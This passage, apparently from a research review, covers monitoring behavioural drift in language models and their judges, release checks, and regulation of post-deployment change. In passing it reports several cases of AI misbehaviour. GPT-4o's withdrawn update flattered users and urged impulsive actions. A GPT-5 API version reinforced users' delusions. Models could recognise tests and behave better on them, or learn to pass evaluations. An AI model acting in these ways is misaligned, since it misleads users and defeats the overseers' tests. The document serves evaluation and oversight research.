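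The e-process is slower than the z-test, typically taking 498 items to detect the lenient judge on HelpSteer2, compared with 130 for the z-test. Li did not try a z-test with a stricter threshold, which would have given fewer false alarms but taken longer. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against the common practice of repeated testing than against the z-test itself.

To find out whether a falling score comes from the judge or from the assistant, the company runs another e-process on the scores of the assistant's answers. If only that process raises an alarm, the company concludes that the assistant has changed. If the e-process on the anchors also raises one, earlier or within a set number of items afterwards (the guard window), the company concludes that the judge has changed.

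With a guard window of 50 items, this rule wrongly attributed the change to the assistant in 29 of 120 HelpSteer2 streams where the judge had become stricter. Widening the window to 300 items reduced these errors to 10, and on TL;DR from 5 to none. The only drawback of a wider window is that the company has to wait longer before it can trust an alarm about the assistant. Having too few anchors is a more serious problem. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 items, the rule attributed 48 of 60 simulated changes in the judge on HelpSteer2 to the assistant, because the main monitor reacted to the stricter scores long before the anchors did.

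After the switch to the lenient judge, the rule never identified the assistant as the source of the change, but this is partly because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores. That monitor also missed some simulated drops in the assistant's quality, correctly identifying 41 of 60 on HelpSteer2 and 56 of 60 on TL;DR. If the judge and the assistant change together, the rule is designed to return "judge", so a real decline can go unreported until the company has recalibrated the judge.

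The anchor monitor also can't detect preference drift. If people's standards change, the judge's scores and the old human ratings both stay the same, even though the judge no longer represents current opinion. The repeat panel can detect this drift by rating the anchor answers again. A change in the panel's ratings suggests that people's standards have shifted, while a change in the judge's scores suggests that the judge has drifted. Once the company adopts the new ratings, it has to restart the anchor monitor from a new baseline.

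### Re-running fixed prompts on released models

To detect changes in the model itself, a tester can send the same prompts to every version. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this in an early and influential comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, recount that performance differed significantly, improving on some tasks and worsening on others. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, adds that the comparison also reported how often a single version gave a different answer when asked again, with rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A difference of that size between two versions could therefore be due to chance.

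Dima and colleagues developed a cheaper check for models that outsiders can reach only through a programming interface (API). They had each model write thousands of short texts, such as fictional reviews and news stories, and measured features like sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They then used a statistical test to compare the distribution of each feature between two sets of texts. The test distinguished the models in their study. It can show a customer that a provider has probably replaced or altered a model, but not whether the change matters.

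Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a much more consequential change. A second language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas in 20-turn conversations. Graders counted harmful behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. In August 2025, the API version of ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as many harmful behaviours as helpful ones. In October, the API model with the same name showed roughly the reverse ratio.

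A change in the judge is unlikely to explain the result. The same dated version of GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations, and the results for the older ChatGPT-4o hardly changed between August and October. The August conversations came from an earlier benchmark by one of the researchers, so small differences in procedure are possible. To explain the result, though, they would have had to affect only one of the two models.

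Kirgis and colleagues also found that API results can differ from what ordinary users see. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. A company that tracks behaviour with automated API tests should therefore run at least some of the prompts through the product itself.

Other studies in 2026 followed models over more releases. Naser, as summarised by Kaplan, traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. *The Moving Target* (2026) examined three successive generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five tests of trustworthiness. Across 36,000 decisions, scores changed between neighbouring generations by much more than chance would produce. A safety score for one generation is therefore poor evidence of how safe the next one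 in the same family will be.

### How many responses a comparison needs

Kirgis and colleagues had 14 conversations for each model and interface, which is enough to notice a tenfold reversal but not a small shift. For a behaviour that a response either shows or doesn't, the number of responses needed from each version is approximately

n = 2.8² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the starting rate and d is the change to detect. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimated change has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, and the extra 0.84 gives a real change of size d an 80% chance of getting there (80% power).

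Detecting a move from 50% to 60% takes about 390 responses per version, and detecting a move from 50% to 52% takes about 9,800. A company with an update budget of 0.02 would therefore need the larger sample to check one behaviour.

The formula assumes that responses are independent, but responses to several wordings of one question are not. Kaplan found that this dependence could triple the variance of a comparison, which would raise 9,800 to 29,400. Giving both versions the same prompts reduces the variance, because differences in difficulty between prompts cancel out.

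### An instrument with a known resolution

Kaplan set out to build a behavioural test that reports its own precision. It measures what he calls disposition, a model's stable tendencies to behave in certain ways. One set of questions tests whether the model declines resources or influence beyond what its task needs, and another tests whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each set has 30 questions in six wordings. A third set consists of 35 harmful requests that the model should refuse. Another language model classifies the replies, and drift is the change in the percentage classified as aligned.

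In a null test, each model answered every question twice, so the true difference was zero. On the self-interest questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. The difference was statistically significant for 2 of the 40 model configurations, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. The classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. Adding questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better classifier.

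The smallest drift the test can reliably detect depends on the model and the questions. It was about 3 points for self-interest in Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, where about 95% of replies were aligned and answers varied little. Without reasoning, and in Llama 3.1 8B, it was between 6.5 and 11 points. For harmful requests it was between 11 and 23 points, so the test could miss a fairly large loss of safety there.

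To check that the test detects real drift, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on medical advice and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. The table shows the change in Qwen's aligned self-interest replies, in percentage points, compared with the same model trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
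| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the test missed almost all of the drift until 90% of the training answers were harmful. In a separate test of the 75% model, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the measured drift from 21 points to 5. This may be because the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. A company that tests a model with reasoning on and then shortens the reasoning to save money could release behaviour its test missed. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

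The instrument has other weaknesses. Readings of the same unmodified model varied by up to 3 points between servers, as much as the smallest drift the instrument is supposed to detect. The questions also look like test questions, and a model could defeat any test of this kind by recognising it and behaving better. Kaplan tried the instrument only on two small models with deliberately induced drift, so its resolution on a large commercial model is unknown.

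His argument for using an imperfect judge is sound within limits. If the same judge scores both versions, its constant biases mostly cancel, though it will still miss changes it cannot recognise. Keeping every reply allows the same comparison after a judge is replaced, because the new judge can score the old replies too.

### What averages hide

In a preliminary version of Kaplan's test, the overall score across seven dispositions fell by only 2.6 points after harmful training, which was within the noise, even though self-interest alone had worsened by about 18 points. Li found the same problem when quality fell slightly on a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics never raised an alarm, while one that tracked each topic separately could detect the drop with the same number of judge calls.

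The obvious remedy is to monitor each important group of users or topics separately. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, suggests treating a subgroup's error rate as a score with its own alarm. Monitoring groups separately requires more data. If a company compares two versions in ten groups and wants to keep the total false-alarm probability at 5%, it has to test each group at the 0.5% level. Detecting a move from 50% to 60% then takes about 670 responses for each version in each group, instead of 390.

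Averaging over a conversation can be misleading too. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall in the chat interface. But ChatGPT-4o's suggestions peaked around the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. ChatGPT-5's pattern is probably safer for a user who is becoming more distressed.

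Two versions can also have the same overall refusal rate but refuse different requests. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes measuring the share of requests whose type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a refusal. If both versions refuse 5% of requests but have no refusals in common, this share is 10%. This measure also needs a null test, because a single version can give different outcomes on two runs. It misses a change from good advice to bad advice, because both count as answers.

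Abbas and colleagues also argue that limits on serious failures should hold within every affected group, and that companies should report failures by severity. They did not test this proposal, but rare failures are hard to measure, which supports monitoring them separately. Detecting a rise in a failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000 responses takes about 235,000 responses per version. Even 3,000 responses without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 0.1%.

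Targeted testing needs far fewer responses. Suppose a model fails only on one kind of request, which makes up a thousandth of all traffic, and its failure rate on those requests rises from 10% to 20%. This is the same overall rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, but a company that tests only those requests can detect it with about 200 responses per version. However, the company has to know which requests to test. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend running a fresh set of prompts alongside the fixed one at every update. People should also read a sample of real conversations to find failures that neither set covers.

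## Release checks and legal limits on change after deployment

A test protects users only if it covers the behaviour that changes and a bad result can stop the release. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had done well on most of the company's checks, although some of its testers had doubts.

### How a flattering model passed its checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the case. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small training changes separately and then combined them into a single model. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals scored the model's responses on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The weight of each signal helped determine how the finished model behaved.

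The April update changed the use of feedback, memory and recent data, partly by adding a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

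A new feedback channel changes the feedback population, because it gives weight to people and reactions that previously had less. Several such changes can combine to reverse which answer is more likely, even when none would do so alone. In an invented example, a user presents a poor business plan, and the reference policy is equally likely to praise it or point out its flaws. The primary signal scores the frank answer 1 point higher than praise, and each of two new signals scores praise 1 point higher. With the KL weight β at 0.5 and only the primary signal, the ideal policy praises the plan 12% of the time. Adding either new signal alone, at 30% of the total weight, raises the figure to 31%, so the frank answer would still be more likely if each signal were tested separately. Adding both at 30% each raises it to 60%.

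OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new model and others the old one, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process tracked it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

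The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had trained the model partly on the same clicks. A model that learns to win immediate approval will tend to do well on these tests even if its advice has not improved. The testers' impressions were vague, but they did not depend on users' immediate approval.

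The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the case, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

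The case is good evidence that a new feedback channel can change behaviour while the usual checks show no problem, but much weaker evidence about the causes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not quantify the effect of any one change. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Separating the effects of three changes would require eight models, one for each combination, or 24 with three random seeds each.

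OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some updates early
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

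In its first statement, OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using feedback. The promise about blocking releases is probably the most important, because OpenAI had released the model despite hearing its testers' doubts.

### A release procedure

A developer can avoid some of these problems by deciding before training which behaviours may change and by how much:

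1. List the important behaviours and set a permitted range for each. Many ranges should be one-sided, since a developer will rarely object if the model corrects more of its users' errors.
2. Compare the new model with the current release on the same prompts. Compare it with a fixed older release too, so that small changes do not add up unnoticed.
3. Test the exact combination of changes that users will get, including the system prompt and memory features.
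4. Release the model to a small, random share of users first, and expand only if every behaviour stays within its range.
5. Keep the previous version ready to run, and practise switching back to it.

In the invented example below, the developer also has an overall budget, an average change of at most 2 percentage points.

| Behaviour | Old model | New model | Change (points) | Permitted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
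| Refuses dangerous requests | 99.0% | 98.8% | −0.2 | Fall of up to 0.5 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 4.0% | 3.5% | −0.5 | Rise of up to 1 |
| Corrects a user's factual error | 90.0% | 89.0% | −1.0 | Fall of up to 2 |
| Advises urgent care when needed | 96.0% | 96.3% | +0.3 | Fall of up to 1 |
| Keeps to a requested length | 85.0% | 87.0% | +2.0 | 5 either way |
| Endorses a user's harmful plan | 8.0% | 14.0% | +6.0 | Rise of up to 2 |

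The average absolute change is 1.7 points, which is within the budget. The developer should still hold the release, because endorsement of harmful plans rose by three times the permitted amount, and better control of length does not make up for the harm to someone who acts on a bad plan. Weighting the average by how often each situation comes up would make the problem even harder to see, because harmful plans are rare.

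With 300 responses from each version, the true value in the last row could have risen by about 4 points, twice the permitted amount, even if the measured change were zero.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compares two ways to reduce such a table to one number. One is to add up the absolute changes, which gives 10 points here, and the other is to take the largest single change, which gives 6. The study measures capabilities rather than behaviours, but the arithmetic is the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the sum for deciding whether a modified model counts as a new one, partly because successive changes in the same direction add up exactly. For a release check, the largest change is more useful, provided the developer compares it with the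 range for that behaviour.

Changes that cancel out within a row affect neither number. For multiple-choice questions, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe a measure called CAPA, which adjusts the rate at which two models agree for the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Suppose both versions answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and choose the same option 90% of the time. Two independent models with that accuracy would agree about 65% of the time, so CAPA is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.71.

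Releasing in stages limits how many people a bad update reaches. One per cent of ChatGPT's audience at the time was 5 million people, enough to reveal fairly rare problems. But OpenAI had tried its update on a small group first, and that group's approval misled the company. Early stages also need evidence beyond users' approval, for example from staff who read consenting users' conversations, or from asking users a week later whether the advice was good.

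A rollback restores the old model, but people may already have acted on the withdrawn model's bad advice. Developers will also have collected clicks on its flattering answers. If those clicks are used in the next round of training, they could reward flattery again, so developers should record which version produced each rated answer.

### Change plans for medical devices

Medical regulation in the United States has a formal version of this procedure. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with a new device, and the FDA reviews the two together. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts for devices that use AI. For software that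 looks for skin cancer in photographs, they might contain the following:

- **Description of modifications:** the manufacturer will retrain the software every three months on new photographs from the same two types of camera.
- **Modification protocol:** it will test each version on a separate set of photographs, and release it only if it detects at least 92% of cancers overall and its detection rate falls by no more than 2 points for any skin tone.
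- **Impact assessment:** retraining should improve detection of common cancers but could worsen it for rare ones, so the test set includes extra examples of those.

The manufacturer cannot use the plan to release a version that fails the test or includes changes the plan doesn't describe, such as support for a third camera or a new disease. The ordinary rules then determine whether the manufacturer needs to make another submission.

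Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The law allows plans for many kinds of device, with or without AI, according to the FDA's 2024 notice of the guidance. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can take another approach that satisfies the law.

A plan of this kind only requires the manufacturer to specify in advance which retraining results it will accept, so no one has to predict what retraining will do to the software.

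### High-risk systems that keep learning in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk AI systems, which include systems that screen job applicants and some safety components of regulated products. Before putting such a system on the market, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements including risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. A "substantial modification" to the system requires a new assessment.

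Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, contains the current wording of Article 3(23). A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act covers systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. Recital 128, an explanatory passage of the Act, adds that the provider must have assessed these changes. It describes the learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a system that updates itself in use better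 than one that a company retrains every three months. That company might not need the exception, because the definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) already excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act but kept the rule on systems that continue to learn. It also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

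Providers also need to know how specific their description of future changes has to be. The amended Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 96* page, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, cover the separate question of which systems count as high-risk. In June, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European research centre on regulation, described guidelines on modification as still in development. CERRE's project received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, among others.

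CERRE discusses a retailer that regularly retrains its applicant-screening system on the last twelve months of applications. Retraining may slightly shift performance between demographic groups. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on which changes the first assessment covered, so providers have a reason to describe future changes broadly. In most of the listed areas, including employment, the provider also carries out the assessment without an outside body. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a manufacturer's plan before the manufacturer can use it. CERRE says that changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, but a provider that sets its own limits could make them very loose.

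Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that a provider could make such limits precise by proving a bound on how far a given amount of fine-tuning can change behaviour. They know of no technique for this and doubt that one will appear soon. The sensitivity bounds for linear reward models and ideal policies do not solve the problem because their assumptions fail for deep networks. Even without being able to predict the change, a provider could enforce a limit by committing, as in an FDA plan, to reject any update whose test results fall outside the stated ranges.

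Release checks work if updates arrive one at a time. If a model's weights change while people are using it, the provider would have to either hold changes back until it had tested them or accept some untested drift between tests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that a continually evaluated model might also learn to pass the evaluations instead of becoming safer. It suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model learns and designing the model so that the parts responsible for safety are separate from those that keep learning, but considers neither idea fully developed.

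Limiting changes to individual systems may also fail to limit changes in a larger service that combines them. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system's provider tested it on ratings that meant something different, so it may now perform worse even though nobody has changed it.

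### Values as well as accuracy

Both regimes work best when there is an independent standard of success. A biopsy can show whether the skin-cancer software was right, regardless of what doctors currently prefer. When a system learns preferences, the judgements used to train it are often also the standard for testing it, so the system and the standard can drift together.

A change plan can still cover a shift in values if a measurable setting represents the value judgement. Suppose the software estimates the probability of cancer and recommends a biopsy above a certain threshold. If doctors consider a missed cancer 20 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the best threshold is 1/(1 + 20), or 4.8%. If they come to consider it only 10 times as bad, the best threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%. A patient with a 7% risk would then no longer get a biopsy, even though the risk estimate was as accurate as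 before. A plan that tested only the estimates would miss this change. If the plan kept the threshold between 4% and 6%, it would allow a small shift in doctors' priorities, but a larger one would fall under the ordinary rules.

The EU rules can also cover some shifts in values. CERRE includes post-training on new human feedback among the changes that may affect compliance. It also points out that a company could change a recruitment system's risks by adjusting the scoring weights in the vendor's settings, without new code or training data.

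However, an unplanned shift counts as a substantial modification only if it affects compliance or the intended purpose. Suppose recruiters start to favour applicants without career breaks, and a system is retrained on their choices. Its measured accuracy, the rate at which it agrees with the recruiters, stays at 85%, but the share of applicants with career breaks who reach the shortlist falls from 30% to 18%. If this puts women at a disadvantage, it may affect compliance with the requirements on bias. If recruiters instead start to value creativity over experience, and this does not affect any protected group, the provider may not need a new assessment, even though different people get interviews.

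Neither exception was designed for a general-purpose assistant like ChatGPT, which in ordinary use is neither a medical device nor a high-risk system. CERRE points out that such a system has no initial conformity assessment, so a regulator has no assessed baseline. It is also unclear what would count as a change. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that storing notes about a user changes a model's input but not the model itself, though it may count as adapting the wider AI system.

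For general-purpose models, they recommend comparing capabilities, such as how difficult a problem each version can solve. They acknowledge that a model's propensities, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but leave the measurement of propensities to future work. Their preferred measure would not detect an update that made a model much more flattering without changing its ability to solve problems.

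## Changing a model's stated values and deciding which changes to follow

A developer can block an update for flattering users only after someone has decided that flattery is wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic write down decisions like this in a specification. Shifts in public opinion may lead a developer to edit the specification, which changes how the model is trained and tested, and therefore how it behaves. The developer can limit change at each step, but first has to decide which shifts in opinion deserve an edit.

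### From public opinion to an edit

*Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to base edits to its specification, the Model Spec, on public opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses per prompt for 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the ideal answer is a matter of opinion. A reasoning model, the Model Spec Ranker, ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

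OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed edits in two ways. In one, a reasoning model drafted edits and kept those that brought the ranker's choices closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the participants' reasons, drafted edits and used a model to check whether the reasons supported each edit. The researcher caught subtleties that the automated method missed, but could not have read the reasons of a much larger group. Staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some and deferring or rejecting others. They were less likely to change rules with higher authority.

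Such a process can stop a passing mood from reaching training, but it can also misread people. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final edits matched what they meant, and the survey didn't let them weigh one principle against another. The ranker's results also depend on the underlying model, so a repeat survey with a newer ranker might find new disagreements even if opinion hadn't changed.

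According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final text. The usual reasons for a change are public feedback, problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. The text typically describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the current model, and staff train and test models against it.

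A model's behaviour can also influence the text. If training produces behaviour that contradicts the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and corrects either the behaviour or the text. Correcting the text may be right if the rule was badly written, but the written standard can then gradually shift to match the model's behaviour.

The five values in the October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that style should now adapt to people's preferences, while objectivity remains a stronger default. A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that request from what the user seems to want to hear. OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect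 the spec. Constantin reports that the company also asked the public where they disagree with the spec's balance.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. Both consist mainly of principles and rules for action, whereas Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasises character and virtue. This difference probably affects how easily a developer can trace the effects of an edit. A change to a rule about political questions should mostly affect political answers, while a change to a description of the model's character could affect answers on any subject. But changing a rule can also have wider effects, because a model may learn the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

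### How far a small edit can change behaviour

The length of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose a grader gives 1 to a response that complies with a rule and 0 to one that doesn't. Adding the word "not" to the rule reverses the scores. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often and the KL weight is 0.5, the ideal policy gives the first response 88% of the time before the edit and 12% after it. The October revision, by contrast, reorganised the whole document but, if Mowshowitz is right, changed little of substance.

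A developer can instead measure an edit by the judgements it changes. Before any training, a ranker like OpenAI's can judge the same pairs of responses under the old and new texts. If 3% of its choices reverse, but 1% also reverse when it applies the old text twice, the edit accounts for about 2 percentage points. Measuring the effect on behaviour takes more work, because the developer has to train copies of the same model on each text, with several random seeds, and compare the results.

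The figures OpenAI published in March measure how well successive models comply with each part of the Model Spec, using a few representative scenarios for each statement in it. Compliance rose, and OpenAI attributes most of the rise to better models and a small part to judging older models by newer rules.

An invented example shows how to separate these effects. An old model complies with the old text in 85% of scenarios and with the new text in 82%. A new model complies with the new text in 88%. Measured against the new text, compliance rose by 6 points, but 3 of those points only make up for the fall in the old model's score when the text changed. This comparison still doesn't isolate the edit's effect on behaviour, because the new model will usually differ from the old one in other ways.

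### When annotators change their minds

How a developer should respond to a change of mind depends on why the annotators' judgements counted in the first place. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension:** annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to consider. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They tended to turn down annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.
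- **Evidence:** annotators help the designers find out about something independent of them, which can be a fact or the standards of a community.
- **Authority:** annotators have a right to decide, as a kind of "mini-legislature". They need to be a random or representative sample of the population, and the company probably has to consent to their authority.

The examples in the table are Coyne's. The responses follow from the roles.

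| Role | Example | Response when annotators change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Excited or neutral tone | Follow them only if the designers agree |
| Evidence about facts | Medication dosage | Find out what they learned and, if it is sound, discard judgements that it contradicts |
| Evidence about a community | Offensive words in popular music | Follow the share in a representative sample, allowing for sampling error |
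| Authority | Whether to say who won a disputed election | Keep the old decision until the panel decides again, then adopt the new one in full |

Gradually discounting old feedback suits only the third row. If a thousand annotators change their minds about a dose after reading the same study, that is one new piece of evidence, and their old judgements are wrong however recent they are. If a panel has authority, averaging its decision with last year's lets people whose term has ended influence the result. Under extension, the model should change as soon as the designers change their minds, even if no annotator has.

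An update budget can therefore conflict with a promise to the public. A company that says a representative panel decides, but lets each decision move the model by only two percentage points, has kept most of the power for itself. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch "misattribution" and warns that it can make responsibility for harm seem to pass from the company to the annotators. In OpenAI's survey, staff made the final decisions, so the survey is best understood as evidence about people's preferences.

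### Five tests of a legitimate change

A legitimate change is one that the model ought to follow by some defended standard. There are several plausible standards, and they can disagree.

Suppose an assistant keeps teenagers' questions about mental health private unless someone is in immediate danger. After accurate news reports about several suicides, the share of adults who want the assistant to tell parents about every such question rises from 40% to 60%. The company investigates and gets the results below, which are invented for this example.

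| Test | What the company finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better information: did people learn something true and relevant? | The reports were accurate | Pass |
| Reflection: does the new view survive careful thought? | After a two-day discussion, which covered the risk that teenagers would stop asking for help, support falls to 45% | Fail |
| Fair representation: did the people affected have a say? | The survey left out teenagers | Fail |
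| Authorised procedure: did the company follow its published rules? | It surveyed adults and reviewed the proposal, as the rules require | Pass |
| No manipulation by the AI: did the assistant leave people's views undistorted? | It had not influenced the debate | Pass |

The information and reflection tests give different results because accurate reports can still be one-sided. The procedure passes because it never required the company to ask teenagers. Passing three tests and failing two doesn't justify the edit, since there is no rule that the tests count equally. The company should wait, because it can fix both failures within weeks by including teenagers and repeating the discussion. Meanwhile, it can keep the exception for immediate danger.

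A developer could also easily fake reflection by having a model predict what people would conclude and skipping the discussion. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's new Model Spec asks the model to help users think, for example before they send an angry email, but not to treat its prediction of their conclusion as their actual decision. The passage also objects to a model privately deciding what future society should choose. The same reasoning applies to a company that trains on predicted opinions.

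### Why preference data cannot settle the question

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. She may have learned that her health has improved. Or training may have led the assistant to soothe her worries because this made her more satisfied than encouraging good habits did. In both cases she first chooses healthy food and later fast food, and she is content with the result.

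If every recorded choice is as likely under learning as under manipulation, no statistical method can tell the two apart using those choices, however many there are. Even knowing exactly how people's preferences change may not show which influence was acceptable, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

The developer can also check what the assistant told Alice, compare her with similar people who used a different version of the assistant, or tell her what the assistant left out and ask her again. If she changes her mind back, the omission probably affected her view. If she doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the omission had no effect, because people sometimes keep a belief after learning that the argument for it was misleading.

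Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting people express preferences about how they are influenced. Alice could say in advance that she welcomes medical facts but not reassurance designed to please her. Someone would still have to decide whether this instruction applies after she withdraws it.

### ProgressGym: following values over nine centuries

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how well training methods follow values as they change over a much longer period. They fine-tuned two sizes of Llama 3 on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, and used the 18 models as stand-ins for people of those centuries. To compare models, they asked each one 5,104 moral questions, condensed its answers into 19 numbers and measured how similar those numbers were.

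The benchmark has three tasks:

- **PG-Follow:** an assistant receives preferences from each century in turn. Its score measures how closely its values match those of the current century.
- **PG-Predict:** the assistant receives the same preferences, but its score gives more weight to the values of later centuries.
- **PG-Coevolve:** the simulated people also learn from the assistant's output, and the score measures how close they come to the values of later centuries.

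The simplest algorithms, called lifelong, retrain the assistant on each century's preferences, starting from either the previous century's assistant or the original model. This choice is much like the one between a reference policy that is reset and one that stays fixed.

Extrapolative algorithms instead train the model on a forecast of people's preferences. They code each preference between two responses as −1 or +1 and extend the trend. If the preference was −1 in the last century and is +1 in this one, a straight line gives +3 for the next. Training on +3 pushes the model harder towards the newly preferred response than training on +1 would.

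| Algorithm | Starts from | Follow, RLHF | Follow, DPO | Predict, RLHF | Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | Previous assistant | 3.6 | 7.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Lifelong | Original model | 4.3 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| First-order forecast | Previous assistant | 0.6 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| First-order forecast | Original model | 6.2 | 6.8 | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Second-order forecast | Previous assistant | 2.6 | 6.7 | 18.1 | 30.1 |
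| Second-order forecast | Original model | 6.8 | 6.6 | 29.5 | 29.8 |

With DPO, following the current century's values did best on both tasks, though the differences were small. With RLHF, the second-order forecast did best, even at following present values. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to its stability, since some other runs damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. In five of the six RLHF comparisons, starting from the original model worked better than building on the previous assistant. The choice of training method mattered more than whether the algorithm looked ahead.

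On PG-Coevolve with DPO, the second-order forecast scored 39.0 and following scored 36.7. With RLHF, following scored 38.6, while both forecasting methods broke the model, so they have no score.

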